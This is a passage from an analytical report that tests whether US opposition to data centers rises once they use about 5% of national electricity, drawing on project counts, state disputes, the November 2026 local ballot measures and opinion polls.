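| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

If $98 billion of the 2025 total came in one quarter, the other three quarters together accounted for $58 billion. Public anger is unlikely to have risen and fallen that sharply, but a few very large projects could easily produce the same pattern.

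The values are also hard to compare. The Powhatan County project would cost $3 billion for 300 megawatts, or $10 million per megawatt. Meta's planned data center in Piqua, Ohio, would cost $1 billion for up to 1,400 megawatts, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about $0.7 million per megawatt. Perhaps one price includes the servers and the other covers only a first phase of building. A tally in dollars would still give the smaller site three times the weight of the larger one. A delayed project is also counted at its full price, even if the delay costs the developer a small fraction of that.

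The first count named every project, so outsiders could check it. Data Center Watch now sells the project-level data, and its free summary for early 2026 combines blocked and delayed projects in a single figure. Press reports that $130 billion of projects were "blocked" are therefore wrong, or at least unsupported. The firm also has some commercial interest in political risk looking serious, because it sells reports on it.

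The number of projects is a better guide than their value, but it has to be compared with a total. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, put the number of pending US data center proposals at more than 1,000 in June 2026, so the 75 projects from the first quarter would be at most 7.5% of them. The 45 projects from the second quarter, however, were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch had started tracking in those months. Data Center Watch searches for disputes, so it will naturally find them at a large share of the projects it follows.

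### How much of the delay comes from opposition

Data Center Watch warns against blaming opposition for every delay. In its first report, it says that permits, the availability of utilities, financial incentives and the wider market also affect a project's schedule, and that each case needs its own assessment.

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, looks at projects that are due to open and finds more ordinary causes of delay. Of 110 data centers due in 2025, 26% were late. One of the firm's analysts told Latitude Media that developers had planned them before the current shortages of labor and equipment. For 2026, Sightline expected between 30% and 50% of 140 projects to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, scarce grid equipment and community opposition as the likely reasons. Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects in February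 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

The counts of nine cancellations and 75 blocked or delayed projects can both be correct, because opponents usually challenge a proposal at the zoning stage, years before its opening date. A project they stop may never appear on a list of data centers due this year. But the difference between the counts makes late openings poor evidence of public opposition.

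### The national timeline

The dates of individual disputes are more useful for testing the 5% claim. The electricity shares below come from Berkeley Lab, and those for 2025 and 2026 are partly or wholly forecasts.

| Year | National share | Signs of opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Below 4.4% | Fairfax County, Virginia, defers a data center indefinitely after neighbors organize |
| 2023 | 4.4% | Virginia groups form a coalition; voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recall two officials |
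| 2024 | 4.7% | Tract withdraws in Arizona; Warrenton, Virginia, votes out a data center's supporters |
| 2025 | ~5.6% | Number of opposition groups reaches 396 |
| 2026 | ~7.1% | More than 300 state bills; Texas freeze; 41 local ballot measures |

Organized opposition existed before 2025. The Data Center Reform Coalition, founded in Virginia in 2023, coordinates 41 conservation, environmental and homeowners' groups. In Cascade Locks, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later. In Warrenton, voters removed every council member who had backed an Amazon data center. By March 2025, Data Center Watch had found 142 opposition groups in 24 states, most of which must have formed when data centers' share of US electricity was below 5% or barely above it.

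IDCA could reply that 4.4% is close to "about 5%", which would be reasonable given the uncertainty in all of these shares. In Computer Weekly's account, opposition also "rises significantly" at the threshold, which allows for some opposition below it. Opposition has certainly risen. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. The later figure is nearly six times the first count, but that count covered only 28 states, so part of the increase comes from a wider search. The definition is also broad, including groups that fight power plants or transmission lines and groups that want higher taxes on data centers but don't oppose building them.

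Even so, opposition seems to have grown much faster after data centers' share of US electricity passed 5% than before. This is the best American evidence for IDCA's claim, but it comes from one country crossing the threshold once, and several other things changed in the same two years. Developers proposed many more sites, the sites got much bigger, and household electricity prices went up. Any of these could have led people to form new opposition groups even if the national share had been 3%. The number of groups also almost stopped growing in the second quarter of 2026, when it reached 843, although data centers' consumption kept rising. By then every state except Hawaii had groups, so there may have been few places left for new ones to form.

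If EPRI's range of 4% to 5% for early 2026 is right, rather than Berkeley Lab's figures, nearly all of this opposition occurred while data centers used less than 5% of US electricity.

### Virginia, Oregon and Maine

States offer a stronger test of the 5% claim because data centers' share of electricity varies widely among them. The site counts come from *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York. The shares for Texas and Maine are rough calculations.

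| State | Data centers, February 2026 | Share of electricity | Strongest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 570 | 28% of Dominion's sales | Lawsuits and lost council seats; a proposed moratorium |
| Oregon | 123 | About 23% | Recall of two officials in 2023 |
| Texas | 407 | 8–11% | Freeze on grid connections in 2026 |
| Maine | 8 | Probably 3% or less | Legislature passes a moratorium in 2026 |

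Virginia fits IDCA's idea best. It had 42 of the 142 opposition groups in early 2025, or 30%, but only 14% of the data centers in Scott's table. At least there, more data centers seem to bring disproportionately more opposition. Data centers' share of Virginia's electricity was far above 5% when the coalition formed, so the state isn't evidence of where opposition begins.

If data centers' share of Oregon's electricity grew steadily, it passed 5% in about 2018 and would have reached roughly 15% by the time of the Cascade Locks recall. Residents there worried about their utility rates and the developer's credibility. The recall came about five years after the state passed 5%, which is a long delay if opposition begins at that level. But Data Center Watch's first report covers only about two years, so it would not include an earlier dispute.

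Maine is at the other extreme. In 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, a moratorium on data centers above 20 megawatts, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The state has eight data centers. Scott gives 5 to 10 megawatts as the typical rating for a data center that a company runs for its own use. Some of Maine's are probably much smaller, but if all eight were rated at 10 megawatts and drew half of that, they would use 0.35 TWh a year, around 3% of the roughly 11.5 TWh that Maine uses.

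Maine, which has hardly any data centers, came closer to a legislated statewide ban than Virginia, where their share of electricity use is perhaps ten times as high. Maine's legislators were trying to keep out large sites that didn't exist yet, as Dutch officials were when they limited hyperscale projects while data centers used 3% to 4% of the country's electricity. A small existing industry may make a ban easier to pass, because there are fewer jobs and less tax revenue to lose. The governor's veto shows that the state government was divided, but a majority in both chambers is still significant opposition.

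### What opponents object to

A good statistical study of opposition would compare counties that received a data center proposal, including those where nobody objected, and check whether objections were more common where data centers used a larger share of electricity. It would also need to control for project size, water supplies, land use and political party. Data Center Watch's list can't support such a study because it leaves out projects that went ahead without opposition, but it does record why people objected to the others.

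Of the six blocked projects and the six largest delayed ones in the first report, seven drew complaints about noise and three drew complaints about electricity demand, the grid or utility rates. Other complaints included building height, traffic, wildlife, property values and the setting of a Civil War battlefield, none of which has much to do with data centers' share of the nation's electricity.

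Electricity has become more prominent since then. Voters' concerns in the 2026 campaign included electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Data Center Watch found that projects with their own power plants tend to attract extra opposition to the plants. They do so even though staying off the grid may keep them from affecting local electricity bills.

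Party affiliation explains little of the opposition. Of the elected officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats. Most big developments are in Republican states, so Republicans would likely outnumber Democrats even if both parties felt the same way. Democrats tend to talk more about the environment, and Republicans more about tax breaks and strain on the grid.

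### State bills and local moratoria

Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. Axios reported new proposals in states including New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma. Filing a bill takes little effort and most bills fail, so the totals are better evidence that politicians thought the subject would interest voters than that states had turned against the industry.

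IDCA also claims that governments move from incentives to regulation at about 5%. State tax laws don't show a clear switch, and governments often regulate and subsidize data centers at the same time. Scott describes how Iowa limited its sales tax exemption for new data centers to 10 or 15 years in 2025, but also created a property tax exemption that starts in 2027. Large data centers in Iowa already used the equivalent of 13% of the state's electricity sales in 2024. Minnesota ended its exemption on electricity purchases in 2025 but kept the one on computer equipment. Kansas introduced an exemption the same year for projects that invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 jobs.

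Local governments have acted more quickly. Many had no zoning rules for data centers and used a moratorium to gain time to write some. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year pause so that its council could see how a project next door turned out. In April 2026, the water utility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year, which stopped one that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing.

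States can override such decisions, and developers can challenge them in court. Mural notes that West Virginia reduced local control over data centers in 2025, although New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill the following May. Officials in Hood County, Texas, dropped a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to intervene. Developers have sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina over zoning decisions. Where moratoria exist therefore depends partly on where state law permits them, and a county without one may still have many residents who oppose data centers.

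### The Texas freeze

On 10 June 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need, the largest American restriction so far. Abbott had been one of the industry's strongest supporters, and in November 2025 he said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". The state already had Senate Bill 6, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes as setting disclosure and power-reduction duties for customers of 75 megawatts or more.

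On 3 August, Governor Abbott went much further and ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the main Texas grid (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). No project could move forward until the audit was finished. Companies had to disclose their electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership, and measures to reduce noise and traffic. ERCOT, which operates the grid, had received requests to connect 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The total was more than five times the grid's record peak demand.

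Those requests can't all be serious, since 90 percent of 474 GW is 427 GW, nine times the combined capacity of all data centers operating in the United States at the end of 2025. An audit is a sensible way to find out which projects are real, and ERCOT had already planned some checks of its own, according to Cobler (2026), *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. The freeze was therefore partly ordinary grid management and would have had some justification even without public opposition.

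Its timing suggests that politics mattered too. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, linked the order to anger in communities across Texas and to Abbott's reelection campaign.

Estimates of the effect depend on what is counted. Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that BloombergNEF calculated the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is more than the country's installed data center capacity at the end of 2025. But many projects fell outside the order, which could delay about 300 large data centers, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The pause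 was also meant to be short. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish by December. The environmental regulator had resumed reviewing permits by 18 November, according to Rains (2026) in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Texas is consistent with IDCA's claim about governments. BloombergNEF counted 8.9 GW of data center capacity in the state, which would use about 39 to 55 TWh a year at 50% to 70% of full power. Texas uses roughly 500 TWh a year, so the data center share is about 8% to 11%. But Abbott was still promoting the industry when the share was probably well above 5%, and he changed his position within seven months. An approaching election and a 474 GW queue explain the change better than a rise of a point or two in the share.

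### The November 2026 votes

Local votes on data centers multiplied during 2026. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states for the year. According to MultiState, a government relations firm, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule requiring their consent to tax incentives for large projects, and ballot measures were spreading after the Maine veto. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had supported a data center. Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* that early results in June showed Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, on course to ban data centers permanently.

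By 3 November, opponents of data centers had won 40 of 41 local measures in 10 states. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects in general. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg headline that the town had "voted in favor of data centers", which overstates the result because the measure was not specific to data centers.

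Forty wins out of 41 is remarkable even for a sample that is far from random. A measure normally reaches the ballot because people nearby have already organized, and residents who are content with their data center have no reason to call a vote. The concentration in Ohio must also partly reflect how easy it is to get a local question on the ballot there. We can't infer from these results how the average American town would vote or how states rank in their opposition.

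Voters in Piqua, a city of 20,000, recalled their mayor and two commissioners for supporting Meta's project. At its full size of 1.4 GW, the data center would have 70 kilowatts of capacity per resident, compared with average US electricity use of about 1.4 kilowatts per person, including offices and factories. Residents could see that the project was enormous without knowing data centers' share of national electricity use.

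Democrats who had campaigned against the data center boom also won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott, despite his freeze, after blaming him for the pace of construction. She wants a moratorium until the state passes protections. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, describes it as lasting until the legislature meets in January to pass them, while Stanciuc notes that the session runs to the middle of 2027. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, has called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts the exemption's projected cost at close to $3.3 billion.

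Winning candidates had positions on many other subjects, so these victories are weaker evidence than the direct votes. Fortune (2025) made the same point after the November 2025 elections, when data centers and electricity prices were issues in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia but no exit poll had tested their effect. President Trump was still defending the industry in August 2026, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

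After the election, Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of the country's planned capacity, Stanciuc reported.

### Record construction and the industry's case

None of this had reduced construction by the middle of 2026. The property firm CBRE found 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of the year, a record and 25% more than a year earlier. Capacity in operation rose by 34% to 10,903 megawatts, also a record. According to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, only 1.4% of the operating capacity was vacant, and customers had already leased 80% of the space still being built.

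Opponents may have had an effect that isn't visible in these numbers. Much of what was under construction in early 2026 had received its permits before the number of opposition groups rose sharply. A project that a county rejected in the spring of 2026 might have opened in 2028 or later, so its absence will only become visible then. Developers can also propose another site nearby, as Tract did in Arizona, and a local victory then moves a data center without reducing the total. Record construction rules out the claim in IDCA's model that growth stalls when data centers use around 6.25% of a developed country's electricity, or at least that it stalls promptly.

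The industry answers its critics mostly by citing tax revenue and jobs. Data centers generated an estimated $733 million in tax revenue for Loudoun County, Virginia, in the 2023 fiscal year, and Meta's site in DeKalb, Illinois, generated $31.5 million in local taxes. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centers with 95,000 jobs and a net fiscal benefit of $2.7 billion in 2024. The Northern Virginia Technology Council estimated that data centers supported about 78,000 jobs in Virginia in 2023. Both job estimates come from business groups and include jobs at suppliers.

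In Scott's breakdown of the Virginia figure, about 17,900 of the jobs were in running data centers, 36,700 were in building them, and the rest were at other businesses. Fewer than a quarter were therefore permanent jobs at the sites. The studies she cites found between 12 and 30 construction jobs for every permanent one. Construction work can last for many years in a place like Northern Virginia, where companies keep building data centers, but a rural county with a single campus will lose most of those jobs when the campus opens.

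A data center can also bring a county a large net gain while costing the rest of the state money. Loudoun County collects property tax from its data centers, while Virginia as a whole gave up nearly $1 billion in sales tax, according to a state audit commission's 2023 study. Thirty-six states have subsidies specifically for data centers, but only 11 disclose which companies receive the money, so residents often can't find out whether a particular site has paid for itself.

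## Opinion surveys and survey experiments

Surveys are better evidence of what the whole public thinks than local votes and opposition groups, because they also reach people with no data center nearby and no strong views. Several pollsters have repeated their questions, so changes in opinion can be compared with changes in data centers' share of electricity.

### Opposition to a data center nearby

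The most widely quoted poll is Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In March 2026, 71% of adults told Gallup they opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Other polls from 2026 put local opposition between 46% and 75%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares two surveys that asked the same question. Volcovici and Lange reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, the same month as the survey in the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). In August, Public First ran a poll for *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*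 (2026), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank that wants more data centers. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) covers a poll for Heatmap Pro from the same week. The latest result is in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from mid-November.

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes an older Harvard survey that is useful for comparison, and Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) gives the survey's results as percentages. The last column below leaves out people who took neither side, and a tilde marks a calculated or approximate number.

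| Source | Survey dates | Sample | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salata Institute | November 2025 | 1,000 | ~32% | ~40% | ~44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | – | 49% | 21% | ~70% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | – | 71% | ~26% | ~73% |
| Volcovici and Lange | June | 4,531 | 57% | 14% | ~80% |
| National Security Institute | June | 3,200 | 65% | ~17% | ~79% |
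| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 61% | 14% | ~81% |
| ITIF | 8–12 August | 2,007 | 46% | 26% | ~64% |
| NationofChange | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | – | – |
| Rasmussen Reports | 15–17 November | 1,045 likely voters | 57% | 35% | ~62% |

The two August polls differ by 29 points, but they took place in the same week, so a change in opinion can't explain the gap. Public First surveyed adults online and asked about ten kinds of development, from housing to power plants. More than a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center. The Heatmap poll covered registered voters, who were contacted by text message and asked about a data center near where they live.

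Most of the gap between the two polls from early spring comes from Annenberg's neutral option. About 30% of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while nearly everyone in Gallup's survey took a side. Among people who took a side, the two results differ by only about three points.

Building a trend from different polls is therefore misleading. The National Security Institute says that local support fell from a little less than half to about 20% in six months, but only the 20% figure comes from its own survey. Still, opposition exceeded support in every 2026 poll in the table, however the question was worded.

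Hatfield's November summary for Pew collects results that Pew had already published, though it is sometimes mistaken for a new poll. The latest survey in Pew's September release, *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026), ran from 20 July to 9 August with 10,548 adults. A majority said they would be uncomfortable if a new data center started operating in their area.

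### The country, the neighborhood and AI

More Americans oppose data centers in their own community than think new ones are bad for the country. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports a poll with The Economist from 28 to 31 August, in which 51% called new data centers bad for the country and 20% called them good. At least one respondent in eight must therefore have opposed a local data center without calling new ones bad for the country.

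In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive effect, and 35% expected an equal mix. Those numbers had barely changed since the spring, while opposition to a local data center had risen by 12 points. The results for these four months do not fit the claim in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026) that sentiment toward AI and toward data centers had declined together.

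Even so, people like data centers less when they know that the purpose is AI. Public First asked whether the US should build more data centers for different purposes. Those for online banking, video streaming and photo storage had 42% support and 24% opposition, while those for training AI models had 31% support and 33% opposition. (ITIF's press release wrongly describes the 42% as "a majority".) Among the youngest adults, support was 41% for the first kind and 31% for AI training, and opposition was 25% and 38%.

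Annenberg found that heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who hadn't used AI in the past month (64%), even though far fewer of them expected AI to harm the country (29% compared with 54%). Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) describes a survey by the polling platform Zencity in which people more familiar with AI were more supportive. But familiarity and use are different measures, and when Annenberg considered both, only use predicted a better opinion of AI.

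Environmental concern may connect the two subjects. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reported that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2025. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that this concern had grown by September 2026.

### How wording changes the answer

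The National Security Institute asked about "the construction of a new data center in your local area" to support AI. Rasmussen began its June question by saying that the computer industry was building "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). "Massive" may put people off, but "needed" gives them a reason to say yes. Rasmussen's November poll found the highest support of any 2026 poll in the table. In a July question, YouGov (2026) described data centers as places for storing and transmitting data and didn't mention AI.

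Survey wording can change the result from opposition to support. In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, voters opposed data centers powered by fossil fuels by 16 points and supported those powered by clean energy by 25 points. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57% opposed a local data center with no AI-specific rules, while 38% opposed one with safety rules. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and the AI Policy Institute for AI regulation, so each tested the condition it wanted to promote. The results suggest that many opponents would accept a data center on some terms, but they don't show which terms matter most.

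Sponsors can also present the same results differently by choosing which answers to add together. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a July survey in which 42% said that data centers provide benefits but need stronger rules, 29% that communities should limit construction, and 14% that communities should support it. ARI, an advocacy group, headlined the 71% who want stronger rules or limits. An industry group could instead report that 56% of voters see benefits in data centers and only 29% want less construction.

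### Why people object, and what they hope to gain

Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in an April web survey. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were worried about quality-of-life problems such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share about economic costs. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that 15% mentioned higher utility bills. Quartz named strain on power supplies and higher bills as the leading concerns in the poll but left out water, which opponents mentioned as often as energy.

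More people cite electricity when they choose from a list of concerns. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, asked 2,187 people in March for their biggest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if someone proposed a data center nearby. According to TechYes' *43 percent of Americans blame data centers* (2026), Pew found that 43% of Americans consider data centers a major reason for rising power bills.

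A common reason for opposing data centers doesn't necessarily distinguish opponents from supporters. In the Harvard survey, 66% said a local data center would raise electricity prices. People who expected lower prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices, but the difference fell by about half when the researchers accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. That finding is weaker than it sounds because "quality of life" may include the effect of higher bills, and someone who already dislikes a project will probably say it would make life worse.

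Gallup's figures also suggest that opinion on data centers is divided more by worry about the environment than by worry about energy. Among people worried about the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who weren't worried. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who weren't. If data centers' electricity share affected opinion mainly through concern about power supplies, we would expect a larger difference between those last two groups.

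Opponents also distrust the companies and the way officials approve projects. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*, the University of Michigan's Ben Green points to tax breaks, heavily redacted contracts and policymakers who sign nondisclosure agreements. Most of the polls measure this distrust poorly because they ask about physical effects rather than how projects won approval.

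Jobs are the most common reason for support. In Gallup's web survey, 55% of supporters mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. The public as a whole is less sure of these benefits. In a January survey in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026), 25% said data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 23% said they were mostly good for local tax revenue. In Zencity's survey, 86% said the effect on the local water supply was important to their support and 85% said the same of electricity costs, compared with 65% for jobs and 61% for tax revenue.

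### Party and distance

Democrats oppose local data centers more than Republicans do, but more Republicans oppose them than support them. Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed. In the Heatmap poll, opposition exceeded support by 75 percentage points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The Republican numbers are striking because President Trump supports the industry.

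The party gap is wider in a July poll by Politico and Public First that asked about data centers within three miles of home. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump's.

Living near a data center seems to make less difference. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) reports that voters in places with existing or upcoming data centers had views similar to the general population's, as did suburban and urban voters in places with contested ones. Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between urban and rural areas. However, Miller's *Rural residents most worried about data centers* (2026) cites a University of Illinois and Purdue University survey in which rural residents were more concerned than others about electricity costs and farmland.

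### Does opinion follow the electricity share?

If opposition depends on data centers' share of electricity, it should rise as the share rises and be higher in places where the share is higher. Polls that repeat the same question over time are the best evidence of whether opposition rises with the share. Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* gives the Heatmap figure for 2025. Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026) summarizes the Virginia results, which are from a Washington Post-Schar School poll.

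| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose one nearby (Heatmap) | 42%, 2025 | 75%, August 2026 |
| Oppose one in their area (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |
| Oppose one in their community (Rasmussen) | 52%, July 2026 report | 57%, November 2026 |
| Mostly bad for home energy costs (Pew) | 38%, January 2026 | 50%, July–August 2026 |
| Mostly bad for quality of life nearby (Pew) | 30%, January 2026 | 49%, July–August 2026 |
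| Comfortable with one in their community (Virginia) | 69%, 2023 | 35%, 2026 |

The timing fits IDCA's claim fairly well. In Berkeley Lab's model, 2025 is the first full year above 5%, and local opposition became a majority view in most polls soon afterward. But the rising share alone can't explain the growth in opposition, because the national share rises by only about 1.5 points between 2025 and 2026 in that model, while opposition in the Heatmap poll rose by 33 points in a year.

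In principle, people who had just learned about data centers could account for the whole increase in negative views of their effect on home energy costs, but not of their effect on quality of life. In January, about a quarter of adults either hadn't heard of data centers or didn't answer, and Pew's percentages count those people in the total. Among the rest, about 51% already thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, about the same as the 50% of all adults who said so in August. On quality of life, only about 40% of those who gave an opinion or said they weren't sure were negative in January, compared with 49% of all adults in August, so some people must have changed their minds.

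Virginia fits the 5% claim least well. Data centers already used far more than 5% of the state's electricity in 2023, yet 69% of voters were comfortable with a new one in their community. Opinion in Virginia then turned against data centers during the same few years as in the rest of the country. The Spokesman-Review reported that this happened even in regions far from the cluster outside Washington, DC.

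Comparisons between states are much less reliable. Clark and colleagues found that supporters of a state ban outnumbered opponents in every state except Wyoming and Alabama. Support was overwhelming in Maine and Vermont, which have few data centers, and high but not overwhelming in Virginia and Texas, which have many. This is the opposite of the pattern IDCA's claim implies. But the ranking of small states is almost meaningless, because a national sample of 2,187 people, spread in proportion to population, would include about nine from Maine and four from Vermont.

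Gallup's regions have larger samples but combine very different states. Opposition was 63% in the West, which includes Oregon, and 75% in the South, which includes Virginia. Data centers use more than a fifth of Oregon's electricity, but that doesn't seem to have raised opposition in the West above the level in other regions. However, Oregonians are a small part of the western sample.

Public First also polled several countries. BizPac Review's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026) reports that 26% of Americans backed building more AI data centers, compared with about 30% in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. Support was lowest in the US and high in India and Nigeria, where data centers probably use little of the electricity, and both results fit the claim. But British support was only about four points higher than American support,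 although data centers' share of electricity in the UK is less than half the US share. Indians and Nigerians may also be more hopeful about AI or more eager for investment of any kind.

### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a description or question. Randomization makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the wording. An ordinary poll can't separate the effect of higher bills from other differences between people who worry about bills and people who don't.

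The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes two such experiments. One compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but treat their response to a proposed data center as a judgment on the whole AI industry. The second examined what kinds of community investment people wanted from developers, by randomly assigning them to one of four conditions and measuring their support before and after. The institute's overview gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much any investment would reduce opposition.

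Contrary to the institute, Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. On a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, data centers scored 0.51 in his survey, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. But he conducted the survey in November 2025, before most of the rise in opposition. By August 2026, data centers were the least popular of the ten developments in Public First's poll, with opponents outnumbering supporters by 20 points. Power plants and other electric infrastructure, the next least popular, had slightly more supporters than opponents.

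The institute's conclusion fits the summer of 2026 better, but it has to be reconciled with Annenberg's finding that views of AI hadn't changed. Perhaps people who already disliked AI began to associate it with data centers. An experiment could test this by telling one group that a data center is for AI and another group that the same data center is for banking.

Asking people what would make them more supportive, or whether a message has done so, is a less reliable way to estimate what would change their opinion. KNPR (2026) reports a Yale survey in which 74% said they would be more supportive if developers helped offset their home electricity costs. After the Rainey Center read voters a favorable statement about water recycling, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% said they had become less supportive. People judge poorly how much a message has changed their opinion, and many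 will agree that a benefit would make them more supportive even if they would still oppose the project.

Hypothetical prices have similar problems. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which support for a local data center halved if it would raise monthly energy bills by $10. At $25, 48% of people who had been open to a project said they would oppose it. The National Security Institute asked opponents and undecided people how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, equal to more than 80 years of the $10 monthly increase. The answers had no consequences for respondents, so they could name a high figure as a protest or an opening bid.

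None of these studies varied the share of electricity that data centers use. To test the 5% claim directly, researchers would tell randomly chosen groups that the national share was 2%, 4%, 6% or 10%, and then ask them about a local project. If people have a threshold at 5%, opposition should jump between the 4% and 6% groups.

### What people know and what they do

Such a jump seems unlikely, because few people follow the subject closely enough to know the national share. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that most Americans felt they didn't know a lot about data centers. Clark and colleagues found that 45% were unsure whether they wanted a national ban. About 10% supported both a ban at some level of government and a data center in their own county, which the ban could have blocked.

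Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) found in January that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Part of the gap may arise because people who have heard little are more likely to say they aren't sure. People may also learn about data centers mainly when a dispute breaks out nearby.

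Fighting a project takes more time and money than opposing it in a survey. In Verasight's poll, 40% said they would sign a petition against a local data center, far more than are likely to sign one. Similar opinions can also lead to very different action. Texans and Michiganders supported a state ban at similar rates in Clark and colleagues' survey, but by late May only one Texas county had banned data centers, compared with 12 in Michigan.

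## Do data centers raise other customers' bills?

Higher bills would be the most direct way for a growing electricity share to turn people against data centers, because even households far from any site pay them. By August 2026, half of Americans thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. That view was probably wrong for the country as a whole through 2024, but since 2025 it has been right for the largest US grid, where data centers have added billions of dollars to the cost of keeping enough power plants available.

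### What a household pays for

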